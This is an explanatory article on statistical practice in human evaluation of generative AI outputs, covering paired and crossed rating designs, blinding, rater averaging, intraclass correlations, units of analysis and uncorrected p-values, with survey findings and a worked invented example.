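# Statistical practice in human evaluation of generative AI outputs: paired tests, rater averaging and uncorrected p-values

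## The design of a small rating study

Human evaluation of generative AI means asking people to judge a system's output, such as a summary, translation, picture or video. Researchers use it because automatic scores follow human opinion only loosely. *How to do human evaluation* (Schuff, Vanderlyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a score that counts the words and word pairs a translation shares with a reference. If the reference is "The boy walked his dog yesterday", then "the boy walked his pet yesterday" and "the boy ate his dog yesterday" get the same score.

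Human raters are slow and expensive, so most rating studies are small, often with a few raters and a few dozen tasks. If one system scores half a point higher than another, the gap may come from the systems or from the particular tasks and raters that happened to be in the study. Researchers use statistical analysis to try to tell these explanations apart, and how well this works depends largely on how they set up the study.

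### From prompt to data table

A task is one prompt or item for which every compared system produces an output. *See Before You Code* (2026) evaluates OmniManim, a system that turns a teaching requirement into a short animation. The study has a typical design but more raters than most. The researchers drew 60 tasks across nine academic disciplines from a benchmark of 500 requirements. OmniManim, the language model GPT-5.4 on its own, and a rival system called Code2Video each made one video per task. The raters were 100 undergraduates. A rater read the requirement and watched all three videos to the end while a supervisor looked on by video call. The rater then scored each video from 0 to 100 on seven dimensions, which are qualities such as clarity or smoothness of motion.

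Each student did this for 12 tasks, and each task went to 20 students. That makes 1,200 pairings of a student with a task, each with 21 scores, for a total of 25,200 scores. For each task, the researchers then averaged the 20 scores that each system's video had received on each dimension. This produced 1,260 averages, or task means.

The students did not know which system had made which video. The files were named video_A, video_B and video_C, and the researchers drew a new assignment of letters for every task. Hiding the source is called blinding, and there is good evidence that it matters. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people work with one of six language models after reading a page that described it accurately, as a stronger model, or as a weaker one. Before using the model, people who had read the inflated description rated its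 intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who had read the deflated one. After three tasks the gap had narrowed but not closed, although the quality of the finished work depended only on which model was really running. These participants judged a model they had worked with, so the effect may differ in size when raters compare finished outputs, but it is still a strong reason to hide the names.

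Neutral labels are not enough to prevent bias. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, warn that people rely too heavily on what they see first. They advise researchers to shuffle the display order and vary which system "A" stands for. In *Harnessing LLMs for Reliable Academic Supervision* (2026), ten raters watched a live demonstration of two systems, labelled System A and System B, on five scenarios. If such labels keep their meaning throughout, a rater who liked System A at the start can keep favouring it to the end. *See Before You Code* avoids this by reassigning the letters for each task, but it did not reassign them for each rater. If the students watched the files in alphabetical order, all 20 raters of a task saw the same system first, and adding raters would not have evened out any advantage this gave it. With three systems there are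 only six possible orders, and Schuff and colleagues suggest splitting the raters evenly among them.

### Rating scales and pairwise choices

Many studies use a scale from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 100. Such a scale is ordinal, which means that 4 is better than 3, but the step from 3 to 4 need not be as large as the step from 1 to 2. Statisticians have argued for decades over whether it is valid to average such ratings, and anyone who computes a task mean assumes that it is.

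Individual raters' scores are also unstable. Elangovan and colleagues cite an experiment in which 65% of users changed their rating of an item when asked again after a short interval. Ratings in the middle of a scale tend to be less stable than those at the ends, which makes it harder to compare two systems that are both fairly good.

The main alternative to rating each output is to show evaluators two outputs of the same prompt side by side and ask which is better. Some studies have found such choices more consistent than ratings, but a choice doesn't show how good either output is. *AVGen-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that generate video with sound, used blind pairwise choices for the quality of speech. For the legibility of on-screen text it used a three-point scale, because two systems that both produce gibberish would tie in a pairwise comparison. *The Human Creativity Benchmark*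 (2026) used both methods on the same prompts, with evaluators first choosing within every pair of outputs and then giving scale ratings. It converted the choices into one score per system with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength such that the gap between two strengths predicts how often one system beats the other.

The number of pairwise comparisons also grows quickly, since *k* systems make *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs. *OmniVR* (2026), a study of film restoration, compared six methods, which made 15 pairs per clip. With 129 clips, each of the 12 annotators answered four questions about each of 1,935 pairs. Scoring every output once would have meant 774 outputs per person.

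### Why every system gets the same tasks

Some tasks are harder than others. For example, a proof of the law of cosines is harder to animate than two force arrows. If system A received the easy tasks and system B the hard ones, A would look better because its tasks were easier. Giving both systems the same tasks removes this problem.

A score can be modeled as the sum of four parts: the general quality of the system, the easiness of the task, the leniency of the rater, and a remainder. If the same rater scores systems A and B on the same task, subtracting B's score from A's removes task easiness and rater leniency, because both scores include them. The result is the difference in general quality between the systems plus the difference between the two remainders. The remainders include each system's strengths and weaknesses on particular tasks, as well as noise. If A is strong in geometry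 and weak in literature, that pattern stays in the differences, which is one reason a study needs many tasks.

The gain in precision has a formula, which *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) sets out for comparisons of two models on the same requests. If *d* is the difference between the two scores on a task, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(d) = \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

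where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of each system's scores across tasks and ρ is the correlation between them. An analysis that ignores the pairing leaves out the last term. Suppose both standard deviations are 0.8 and the correlation is 0.5. The variance of a difference is then 0.64, against 1.28 without pairing. Over eight tasks the standard error of the average difference, which is its typical distance from the true value, falls from 0.40 to 0.28.

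Pairing helps more when the systems tend to do well and badly on the same tasks. In a worked case in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), it cuts the variance by a third. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) reports measured gains for image classifiers tested on clean and degraded versions of the same pictures. Pairing reduced the standard error by about 40% for digital corruptions, but by less than 10% in the most extreme condition, where scores on the degraded pictures hardly varied. Both papers use automatic scores, so their figures are weak evidence of how large the gain is for human ratings. The same algebra applies to human ratings, however, and pairing takes no extra work once every system has done every task.

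### Crossed and partly crossed designs

In a crossed design, every rater scores every system on every task. Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, had three Bangla speakers rate the emoji summaries that eight language models wrote for 290 sentences, which gave 6,960 scores with none missing. The raters used the five-point scale very differently, with average scores of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. In a crossed design, these differences do not favour any system as long as a rater's severity shifts all of that rater's scores by the same amount. For the same reason, correcting for rater severity left the team scores unchanged in *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative teams working with and without AI. If a rater is generous to one system in particular, subtracting the rater's overall severity does not remove that bias.

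Full crossing takes a lot of rater time. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 people each rated ten models on 62 questions, which took about 60 hours per person. But each participant put the questions to the models personally and rated the answers they received, so two raters scoring the same model on the same question could have read different answers. Some of the apparent disagreement between raters may therefore be variation in the outputs.

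Most researchers who want many tasks settle for a partly crossed design, in which each rater sees only some of the tasks. *Verify What Matters* (2026), on the generation of long videos, includes one fully crossed study and one partly crossed study. In the first, 25 raters scored four systems on all 24 groups of shots. In the second, each of 16 raters scored four systems on 12 groups. *See Before You Code* also used a partly crossed design, with each student seeing 12 of the 60 tasks.

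In these partly crossed studies, a rater who receives a task scores every system on it. Otherwise, a lenient rater might receive mostly one system's outputs and raise its average. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. They collected professional ratings of machine translations, with three raters for every document, and simulated many smaller studies by drawing subsets of the ratings. They then measured how often a second simulated study ranked systems in the same direction as the first for every significant difference the first had found. For English to German, giving all translations of a document to the same rater roughly doubled that rate compared with assigning translations freely. It also helped for English to Chinese. Giving each rater equal numbers of outputs from every system, but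 from different documents, brought part of the benefit.

In a between-subject design, each person rates only one system. This spares raters fatigue and prevents one system's outputs from affecting how they rate another's. But differences in raters' leniency don't cancel out when the systems are compared, so the study needs many more people.

### The terms of a statistical test

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the systems do not differ. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Suppose system A beats system B on every task in a five-task study. If neither system were better and ties were impossible, each task would be a coin toss. The chance of either system winning all five would be 2 in 32, so the p-value is about 0.06. This is the probability of such a one-sided result if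 the systems are equally good, not the probability that they are equally good.

By convention, researchers call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05. A false positive is a significant result when there is no real difference, and the 0.05 threshold limits its probability to 5% for a single test. A false negative is a failure to detect a real difference. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size, and a common target is 0.8. Schuff and colleagues work through a fictional comparison of three summarisation systems that needs 23 people to reach that target if everyone rates all three systems, and 128 if each person rates only one.

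A confidence interval gives a range for the size of the difference. If the study were repeated many times and a 95% interval calculated each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The repeated studies could use new tasks, new raters or both, and the interval will be too narrow if the calculation ignores the variation from whichever would change.

### A running example

The following data are invented. Three raters score systems A, B and C from 1 to 5 on a single dimension. The design is crossed, so every rater scores every system on each of eight tasks, giving 72 scores. Averaging over the raters gives 24 task means, one for each system on each task. For each task, the table gives the difference between the means of A and B, and the order of all three systems by mean.

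| Task | A minus B | Order, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1/3 | A, B, C |
| 2 | +2/3 | A, B, C |
| 3 | +4/3 | A, C, B |
| 4 | −1/3 | B, A, C |
| 5 | +1 | A, B, C |
| 6 | +5/3 | A, C, B |
| 7 | +2 | A, B, C |
| 8 | −2/3 | B, A, C |

The differences are multiples of one third because each task mean is the average of three whole numbers. On task 1, for instance, A's three scores total one point more than B's, so the means differ by a third of a point. The average difference over the eight tasks is 0.75 points in favour of A.

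The analyst has to make three choices before calculating anything further. One is the unit of analysis, meaning what counts as one independent observation. The comparison of A with B could rest on eight tasks, on three raters, or on 24 pairs of individual scores. Using all 24 pairs treats three opinions about the same two outputs as independent evidence. The choice between tasks and raters depends partly on whether the conclusion is about these three people or about people like them. Sadab and Sakhawat compared eight systems, which makes 28 pairs, and found 19 significant differences when they used the sentence as the unit but none when they used the rater.

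Researchers must also choose a test. A signed-rank test uses the signs of the differences in the second column and the ranks of their sizes. A bootstrap interval resamples the same differences to show how uncertain their average is. A Friedman test compares all three systems at once and needs only the orders in the last column.

Finally, the analyst must decide whether to correct for the number of tests. Comparing every pair among three systems takes three tests per dimension. *See Before You Code* compares OmniManim with two rivals on seven dimensions and an overall score, which makes 16 tests. If there were no real differences, 16 tests at the 0.05 threshold would produce 0.8 false positives on average. Correction lowers that number by requiring stronger evidence in each test, but some real differences may then go undetected. In the emoji study, 13 of the 19 significant differences between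 systems remained significant after correction.

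## What published papers report about their raters and tests

Readers can judge a study's unit of analysis, test and correction only if the paper describes them, and many papers leave out much simpler facts. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers on long-form text generation and recorded which details of the human evaluation each paper reported. Their review covered free text such as summaries, stories and dialogue, but excluded translation and code.

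### How Mei and colleagues chose and coded the papers

The researchers began with 9,172 papers published between 2023 and 2025 in five language-processing conference series. A keyword search kept 8,408 of them. The researchers then used votes from three language models to select papers that studied long-form generation and had people judge the outputs, which left 1,891. They checked 50 papers that had been rejected only for lacking a human evaluation and found that three did contain one. From the selected papers published in 2024 and 2025, they drew 356 to read in full and excluded 72 that did not qualify, leaving 284.

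The sample over-represents ACL 2024, which supplied 135 of the 356 papers. Those 135 are about three quarters of that conference's eligible papers, compared with only a fifth for ACL 2025. The researchers had planned to read more papers but changed the plan partway through.

Five coders answered 37 questions about the papers. Twenty of the questions covered core items a paper could report, such as the number of raters or their pay. The coders gave credit for any information, however vague, and looked only at the first human evaluation in each paper. The typical paper reported 7 of the 20 items, and none reported all of them. Some items don't apply to every study, but Mei and colleagues expected most papers to report 15 or 16.

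After training, the three less experienced coders answered the questions for five papers, and the researchers compared their answers with those the two lead authors had agreed on. The answers matched 81% of the time on yes-or-no questions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was 69% on multiple-choice questions that allowed only one answer and 53% on those that allowed more than one. A summary elsewhere in the paper gives different figures, including 73% for the yes-or-no questions. After this test, one person coded each paper, and one of the lead authors checked 105 of the papers that others had coded.

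The survey's percentages also have sampling error. With 284 papers, a share of 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points. The caption to the paper's main chart gives errors of this size, but an appendix gives standard errors about 22 times smaller, apparently because the researchers divided by the square root of 500, the number of bootstrap resamples. The smaller figure measures only how much the average of the resamples would change if they ran the resampling again. Given both sources of error, a gap of a few points between two of the percentages means little.

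### Numbers of raters and samples

Of the 284 papers, 77% reported the number of raters. The median and most common number was three, and a fifth of these papers used two. Sample sizes, reported in 85% of the 284 papers, ranged from 10 to 23,040, with a median of 170.

A sample in this survey is one example shown to raters, so one task can produce several samples. If a paper compares four systems and counts every output, 170 samples come to about 42 tasks. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, avoided this ambiguity by counting the source documents whose summaries raters saw. They surveyed 58 papers from 2017 to 2019 that presented new summarisation systems. Of these, 22 used 20 to 34 documents, the most common range, and another 11 used exactly 100.

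Researchers seem to choose these numbers by custom. None of the 284 papers used a power analysis to work out how many tasks or raters it needed. An earlier survey, *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), found no power analysis among 48 papers from 2021 with human evaluations, most of which used about 100 data points. Another, *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), found none among 39 papers on summarisation.

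A study's design can be unclear even when the paper gives the number of ratings per output. Steen and Markert note that three ratings for each of 100 summaries could come from three people who rated every summary or from 300 people who rated one each. Only 26 of the 95 rating studies in their survey described the design in full. Reporting was also incomplete in image generation. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) covers 37 papers from computer vision conferences, of which 20 included a human evaluation. Eighteen of the 20 gave the number of samples, but only four gave the number of ratings per sample.

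Among the papers in Mei and colleagues' survey that gave some description of their raters, half used people they called domain experts, 31% used students and 13% used the paper's own authors. Authors have a stake in the result and may recognise their own system's output even without a label. The survey can't show how many studies guarded against this, because none of its 37 questions asks about blinding or the order in which raters saw the outputs.

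### What researchers do when raters disagree

Of the papers with more than one rater, 51% reported a measure of agreement between raters. Mei and colleagues do not always treat a missing figure as a fault. If raters discuss each output until they agree, for instance, a measure of agreement adds little information. Low agreement is also hard to interpret, since it can come from unclear instructions or real differences in taste.

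Papers were less likely to explain what happened to the disagreements. In 202 of the 284, the coders found no information about this. The other 82 break down as follows:

| Method | Papers | Share of the 82 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 31 | 38% |
| Averaging | 20 | 24% |
| Reaching a consensus | 14 | 17% |
| Picking one rater's judgement | 4 | 5% |
| Other | 13 | 16% |

Only 20 papers in the sample reported averaging ratings across raters. The true number is probably much higher, because any paper that gives a mean rating for each system has averaged over raters, whether or not it describes this as a way of handling disagreement. Majority voting suits yes-or-no judgements and pairwise choices, and these were about as common in the sample as ratings on a scale.

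Averaging raters' scores and taking a majority vote can favour different systems. On task 1 of the running example, system A's three scores total one point more than system B's. If one rater put A three points ahead and the other two each put B one point ahead, the average would favour A but a majority vote would favour B.

Readers need the individual ratings to try a different method, but papers rarely release them. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* found that one of the 48 papers it examined had released them, and *Revisiting the Gold Standard* found that four of 39 had.

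### How many language papers report a test

Mei and colleagues found "statistical metrics" in 9% of papers. Their coders looked for a standard error, a standard deviation or a confidence interval, so the 9% is not the share of papers that ran a significance test. A paper that gave only a p-value from a signed-rank test would not be counted. The 9% would include a paper that gave only the standard deviation of its ratings, which shows how widely the ratings vary but not whether two systems differ.

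The evidence on significance tests comes from older surveys. *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 89 papers from two 2018 conferences and found that 33% of those with a human evaluation analysed it statistically. Later surveys mostly found lower rates. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) reports 24% for experiments at a 2019 conference, *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* reports 25% for papers from 2021, and *Hierarchical Evaluation Framework* (2023) reports 16% for 173 papers.

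Statistical testing appears more common in summarisation. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* found tests in 27 of 39 papers (69%), whereas Steen and Markert's earlier survey of the same field found no statistical evaluation in 32 of 58. This could be a real improvement, but the two surveys selected papers differently, and the later one is small. The 69% also includes any test, whether or not it was appropriate. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* says that its coders also recorded only whether a test was present, not whether it was the right one.

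### What has changed since 2018

The survey by van der Lee and colleagues is the best starting point for a comparison over time because it covers several of the same questions as the 2026 survey.

| | Papers from 2018 | Papers from 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State the number of raters | 55% | 77% |
| Median number of raters, where stated | 4 | 3 |
| Median number of items or samples, where stated | 100 | 170 |
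| Report agreement between raters | 12.5% | 46% |

Researchers now appear much more likely to report rater agreement, and coding error alone can't easily explain so large a gap. Some of the gap may come from the choice of papers, since the 2018 survey included machine translation and the later one did not. Panels of raters have stayed small. The two surveys' figures on statistics, 33% and 9%, count different things, so they are not evidence of a decline.

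Van der Lee and colleagues also found that 83% of the papers that gave the relevant numbers used a crossed design, in which every rater saw every example. Only 12.5% of papers gave other design details, such as the order of presentation or how the researchers randomised it. The 2026 survey has no matching figures, so it is unclear whether crossed designs are still as common.

A later, longer article by the same group, *Human evaluation of automatically generated text* (2021), links recommendations to each stage of a study, from planning to release. There is little sign that reporting has improved in the last few years. Mei and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to answer their questions for the papers they could not read themselves, and the rates stayed roughly level from 2023 to 2025. On the question about standard errors and intervals, the model matched the human coders 94% of the time, but answering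 "no" for every paper would have been right about 90% of the time.

### Which tests researchers choose

Human-computer interaction has better evidence on which tests researchers use. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, searched the 2024 proceedings of CHI, the field's main conference, for full papers containing the word "questionnaire" or "Likert", a common type of rating scale. They drew 100 of the 558 results at random and kept 94. Papers that gave only summary statistics for their ratings did not qualify, so the review can't show how many papers contain no test at all.

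Syiem and Velloso counted 257 omnibus tests, which ask whether there is any difference among several groups or conditions. Friedman tests made up 56 of these and Kruskal–Wallis tests another 70. Both use ranks, but Kruskal–Wallis tests suit designs in which different people rate each system. The remaining 131 were forms of analysis of variance, which compares averages, and 60 of those first transformed the data into ranks.

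They also counted 309 pairwise comparisons. The signed-rank test was the most common, with 61 uses, followed by the paired *t*-test with 54. The paired *t*-test divides the average difference by its standard error, so it uses the sizes of the differences instead of their ranks. In 39 cases, a paper mentioned a follow-up test without naming it. They counted each use of a test, so a paper that measured many qualities could contribute many times.

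The signed-rank test was also the most common follow-up to a Friedman test. Syiem and Velloso consider this combination inconsistent, because the signed-rank test subtracts one ordinal rating from another and the Friedman test does not. Even so, the two tests in the running example are standard choices in this field.

The unit of analysis may differ, however. Participants in a CHI study often rate their own experience with a system, so each pair in a signed-rank test is usually one person's ratings under two conditions. In a study of AI outputs, each pair can instead be one task's mean ratings under two conditions. The counts measure how popular the tests are, but not how often researchers apply them over tasks.

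### How often researchers correct for multiple comparisons

Surveys report much less about corrections. Van der Lee and colleagues discuss the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 16 tests, each p-value would have to fall below about 0.003 instead of 0.05. They write that researchers in language generation are increasingly aware of the multiple-testing problem but do not apply the correction systematically. They give no count. Mei and colleagues did not ask about corrections. Steen and Markert list the tests that papers used, but not whether the researchers corrected the results. Syiem and Velloso state in a footnote that they did not record which corrections researchers used with the pairwise comparisons.

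In their advice for reviewers of speech synthesis papers, *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025) consider suitable pairwise tests sufficient and warn that a Bonferroni correction can make real differences harder to detect. They also accept a single overall test followed by pairwise comparisons. In their checklist, they ask authors to name the statistical test but not to say whether they corrected for the number of tests, so a paper can meet the checklist without reporting this.

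The closest evidence comes from research on robots. In *Four Years in Review*, Schrum, Johnson and colleagues (2020) examined 110 papers published from 2016 to 2019 at the main conference on human-robot interaction. They found that only three applied proper tests to properly designed Likert scales. Common mistakes included missing corrections for multiple tests, scales with too few questions and tests with unchecked assumptions. The figure of three papers covers all these mistakes together, so it does not show how many papers left out a correction they needed. A survey measuring that rate would have to count only the papers that ran several tests. People's attitudes to robots also differ from ratings of generated text or video.

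No one knows how often researchers who collect human ratings of generative AI outputs correct their p-values for multiple testing. If a paper gives p-values and does not mention a correction, a reader has no reliable figure for how likely they are to be uncorrected. If the p-values are known to be uncorrected, the reader can apply a Bonferroni correction, as long as the paper gives exact values and makes clear how many tests the researchers ran.

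## What averaging several raters does

When several people score an output, most researchers average the scores into a task mean and compare the systems on those means. Averaging reduces some kinds of error but not others. The model of a score as system quality, task easiness, rater leniency and a remainder isn't detailed enough to show which, because the remainder combines several components that averaging affects differently.

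### The variance of a difference between two systems

In a crossed design, the score that rater *r* gives to system *s* on task *t* can be written as

$$y_{str} = \mu + a_s + b_t + c_r + (ab)_{st} + (ac)_{sr} + (bc)_{tr} + e_{str}$$

Here μ is the overall average, and the next three terms are the system's quality, the task's easiness and the rater's leniency. The terms in brackets are interactions. The system-by-task interaction is large if a system does unusually well on some tasks and badly on others. The system-by-rater interaction is large if some raters like one system more than other raters do. The task-by-rater interaction is large if some raters are generous on certain tasks, whichever system made the output. The last term, the residual, contains the noise in a single rating and anything peculiar to one combination of system, task and rater. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments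 with More Than One Random Factor*, point out that researchers can't separate these two parts unless raters score the same output more than once.

Now average each system's scores over *N* tasks and *R* raters, and subtract B's average from A's. Task easiness, rater leniency and the task-by-rater interaction all cancel, because they enter both averages equally. What remains is the true difference in quality plus the averages of three kinds of leftover term. Averaging *N* independent terms divides their variance by *N*, and subtracting one independent term from another doubles it. So

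$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y_A - \bar y_B) = \frac{2\sigma^2_{st}}{N} + \frac{2\sigma^2_{sr}}{R} + \frac{2\sigma^2_{e}}{NR}$$

where the three variances belong to the system-by-task interaction, the system-by-rater interaction and the residual. Judd and colleagues give a formula with the same three sources of error for psychology experiments. Their participants correspond to raters, and the words or faces that participants respond to correspond to tasks. (They code the two conditions as +1 and −1, which puts their interaction variances on a different scale.)

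The number of tasks does not appear in the middle term. If a panel of three happens to like system A's style, it will like that style on 800 tasks as much as on eight. Suppose the three variances are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, in the order of the formula. The error then shrinks as follows:

| Tasks | Raters | System-by-task term | System-by-rater term | Residual term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
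| 8 | 3 | 0.075 | 0.067 | 0.050 | 0.44 |
| 80 | 3 | 0.008 | 0.067 | 0.005 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 30 | 0.075 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.29 |
| 80 | 30 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.12 |

With three raters, the standard error would still be 0.26 even with unlimited tasks. Power is limited for the same reason. Judd and colleagues show that if the number of participants or the number of targets stays fixed, increasing the other generally raises power only to some limit below one. They say this surprises many researchers, who expect a large enough sample of participants to make up for using only a few words or pictures.

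Researchers can reduce the first term without asking anyone to rate more by giving each rater different tasks. Judd and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of ratings per person, giving every participant different targets always yields more power than giving everyone the same ones. With the variances above, three raters who each score both systems on eight tasks of their own cover 24 tasks, and the standard error falls from 0.44 to 0.38. But no two people rate the same output, so the researchers can't measure how far raters agree. For studies in which each response is a burden, Judd and colleagues suggest a compromise. Thirty participants who give 15 responses per condition can be split into three groups of ten, each with its own 15 targets, so that the study covers 45 targets instead of 15.

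### Agreement between individuals and the reliability of an average

Researchers often defend a small panel by reporting an intraclass correlation, or ICC, which is the share of variance in ratings that comes from real differences between outputs. Let *T* be the variance of the outputs' true scores, and let *E* be the variance that one rater's errors add, including differences in leniency. The ICC for a single rater is *T*/(*T* + *E*). If *k* raters make independent errors of the same typical size, averaging their scores divides *E* by *k*, and the ICC of the average is *T*/(*T* + *E*/*k*). This can be rewritten so that only the single-rater figure is needed:

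$$\mathrm{ICC}_k = \frac{k\,\mathrm{ICC}_1}{1 + (k-1)\,\mathrm{ICC}_1}$$

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of several raters from the reliability of one. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026), two specialists rated each written hearing consultation, and the reported ICC for one rater was 0.57. The formula gives 2 × 0.57 / 1.57 = 0.73 for the average of two, which matches the figure in the paper. It also fits the emoji ratings that Sadab and Sakhawat collected, where the ICC rises from 0.116 for one rater to 0.282 for the average of three.

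With many raters, the ICC for their average can be much higher than the ICC for a single rater. In the OmniManim evaluation, 20 students scored each task. If the single-rater ICC in such a study were 0.2, one person's scores would account for only about 4% of the variance in another's, but the ICC for the average of 20 would be 4/4.8 = 0.83. The second figure is roughly the correlation to expect between this panel's averages and those of another 20 people drawn from the same population. It can be high because individual errors largely cancel. Similarly, an ICC of 0.90 for the average of 20 raters requires a single-rater ICC of only 0.31. If a paper gives an ICC without saying which kind it is, readers can't tell whether a high value reflects close agreement between raters or just a large number of them.

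Even the right ICC can mislead when the aim is to compare systems, because it reflects differences between all outputs, and many of those come from the tasks. Raters may agree perfectly that answers to hard questions are worse than answers to easy ones and still disagree about which system is better. Differences in task difficulty then raise the ICC, even though they cancel out when systems are compared on the same tasks.

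A large gap between systems also raises the ICC. Li and colleagues calculated their ICC over 116 consultations, half by an AI system and half by human audiologists, and the AI scored much higher. The averages and standard deviations in the paper imply that the gap between the two groups accounts for about 60% of the variance in the averaged scores. The raters therefore agreed partly because they scored the AI's consultations higher than the audiologists', and the ICC is weaker evidence that they could rank consultations within either group.

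The Spearman–Brown formula also assumes independent errors. If all the raters share a bias, such as favouring whichever output they see first, the ICC counts that bias as agreement.

### Fixed and random raters

The middle term of the variance formula matters only if the conclusion is meant to apply to a wider population of raters, in which case the raters are treated as random. If the conclusion concerns only the raters in the study, they are treated as fixed.

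The distinction became well known through the study of language, where the psychologist Herbert Clark described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973. A researcher might compare reactions to nouns and verbs by showing participants a few words of each kind, averaging over the words and testing over the participants. A significant result would be evidence that other people would react the same way to those words, but it would not show that nouns and verbs differ in general, because a few of the chosen verbs might have been difficult. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with no real effect and found that, in extreme cases, a test over participants alone or over words alone gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

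The problem persisted in other fields. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) wrote that researchers seldom accounted for the sampling of stimuli, despite numerous warnings. They proposed models that treat both participants and stimuli as random.

Researchers who evaluate AI outputs often do the opposite of the psychologists, averaging over people and testing over tasks. This treats the tasks as random and the raters as fixed. A panel's general preference for system A shifts the difference between the systems by the same amount on every task, so it adds nothing to the spread of differences across tasks. Because the test estimates error only from that spread, its standard error leaves out the middle term. With eight tasks, three raters and the variances used above, the standard error would be about 0.35 instead of 0.44.

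Treating raters as fixed is legitimate when only those raters' judgments matter. A newspaper that wants to know which summariser its three editors prefer can do this, and the result supports a claim about new articles judged by the same three people. Treating raters as fixed also does little harm when raters barely differ in which system they favour, which is more plausible when they count factual errors against written rules than when they judge style. But three raters give a poor estimate of how much raters in general differ on this, so close agreement among them is only modest evidence that raters in general differ little.

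Many papers draw broader conclusions than these cases allow. If three graduate students prefer system A and the paper concludes that people prefer it, the students are a sample of people, and the analysis should include the error from sampling them.

The running example shows what task means can hide. Here is one set of individual differences that would produce them, with each entry giving a rater's score for A minus the same rater's score for B:

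| Task | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 0 | −1 | +1/3 |
| 2 | +2 | 0 | 0 | +2/3 |
| 3 | +2 | +1 | +1 | +4/3 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1/3 |
| 5 | +2 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 6 | +3 | +1 | +1 | +5/3 |
| 7 | +3 | +2 | +1 | +2 |
| 8 | +1 | 0 | −3 | −2/3 |
| Average | +2.00 | +0.50 | −0.25 | +0.75 |

Rater 1 prefers A on every task and accounts for most of the overall difference, while rater 3 slightly prefers B. The same task means could have come from a more even panel, with average differences of +1.00, +0.75 and +0.50 for the three raters. A paired *t*-test over the three raters gives a p-value of 0.37 for the ratings in the table and 0.04 for the more even panel. Any test that uses only the task means gives the same result for both panels. Publishing each rater's average difference takes one line and would let readers tell the panels apart.

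### Counting every rating as an independent observation

Some researchers skip the averaging and put every pair of ratings into the test. With the ratings in the table, the results of a paired *t*-test depend heavily on the unit of analysis:

| Unit of analysis | Observations | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair of individual ratings | 24 | 0.28 | 0.015 |
| Task | 8 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
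| Rater | 3 | 0.66 | 0.37 |

The average difference is 0.75 in all three rows, but only the test on 24 pairs gives a significant result. That test is the hardest of the three to justify because it treats all 24 differences as independent, even though each pair of outputs contributes three of them and each rater's taste affects eight. Its standard error is therefore too small.

The error can be large even in a small study. With the earlier variances, eight tasks and three raters, pooling all the pairs gives a standard error of about 0.28, but the correct figure for generalizing to new tasks and new raters is 0.44. If the systems were equally good, a pooled test at the 0.05 threshold would find a significant difference nearly one time in five. The pooled standard error is too small even if the raters are treated as fixed, because the correct figure is then 0.35.

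Li and colleagues used both a pooled test and a sounder one to compare an AI system with 17 practising audiologists on 58 simulated cases. For each case, the AI and one of the audiologists separately consulted the same simulated patient by text. Two of four audiologists then rated each transcript on a 21-item form, without knowing who had written it. In 115 instances, the same rater scored both consultations for a case. The AI scored higher in 107 of these rater-case pairs, tied in three and scored lower in five. A one-sided sign test on the pooled pairs, which uses only the direction of each difference, gave a p-value below 10⁻²⁰.

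The 115 pairs come from only 58 cases and four raters, so they are not independent, and the sign test's p-value is unreliable. But the sign test was only a supporting check. In the prespecified primary analysis, Li and colleagues averaged the two raters' scores for each consultation, took one difference per case, and ran a two-sided paired *t*-test on the 58 differences. The AI scored an average of 1.35 points higher on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 1.54, and it scored higher in every case.

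Averaging first removes the double counting of cases, but the 58 differences still depend on the same four raters. Each rater favoured the AI on average, but by margins ranging from 0.64 to 2.34 points, a clear sign of system-by-rater interaction. With the rater as the unit, the smallest possible p-value from a one-sided sign test is 1/16, or about 0.06, even when all four raters favour the AI. This is a reason to doubt the extreme precision of the published p-values but not the direction of the result, since the AI stayed at least 1.10 points ahead whichever rater Li and colleagues left out. The size of the gap is less certain, especially how much it differs between languages. The AI's lead was nearly twice as large in Chinese cases as in English ones, but the rater with the largest gap scored only Chinese consultations. Without that rater, the lead in Chinese fell from 1.75 to about 1.3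 points, compared with 0.91 in English.

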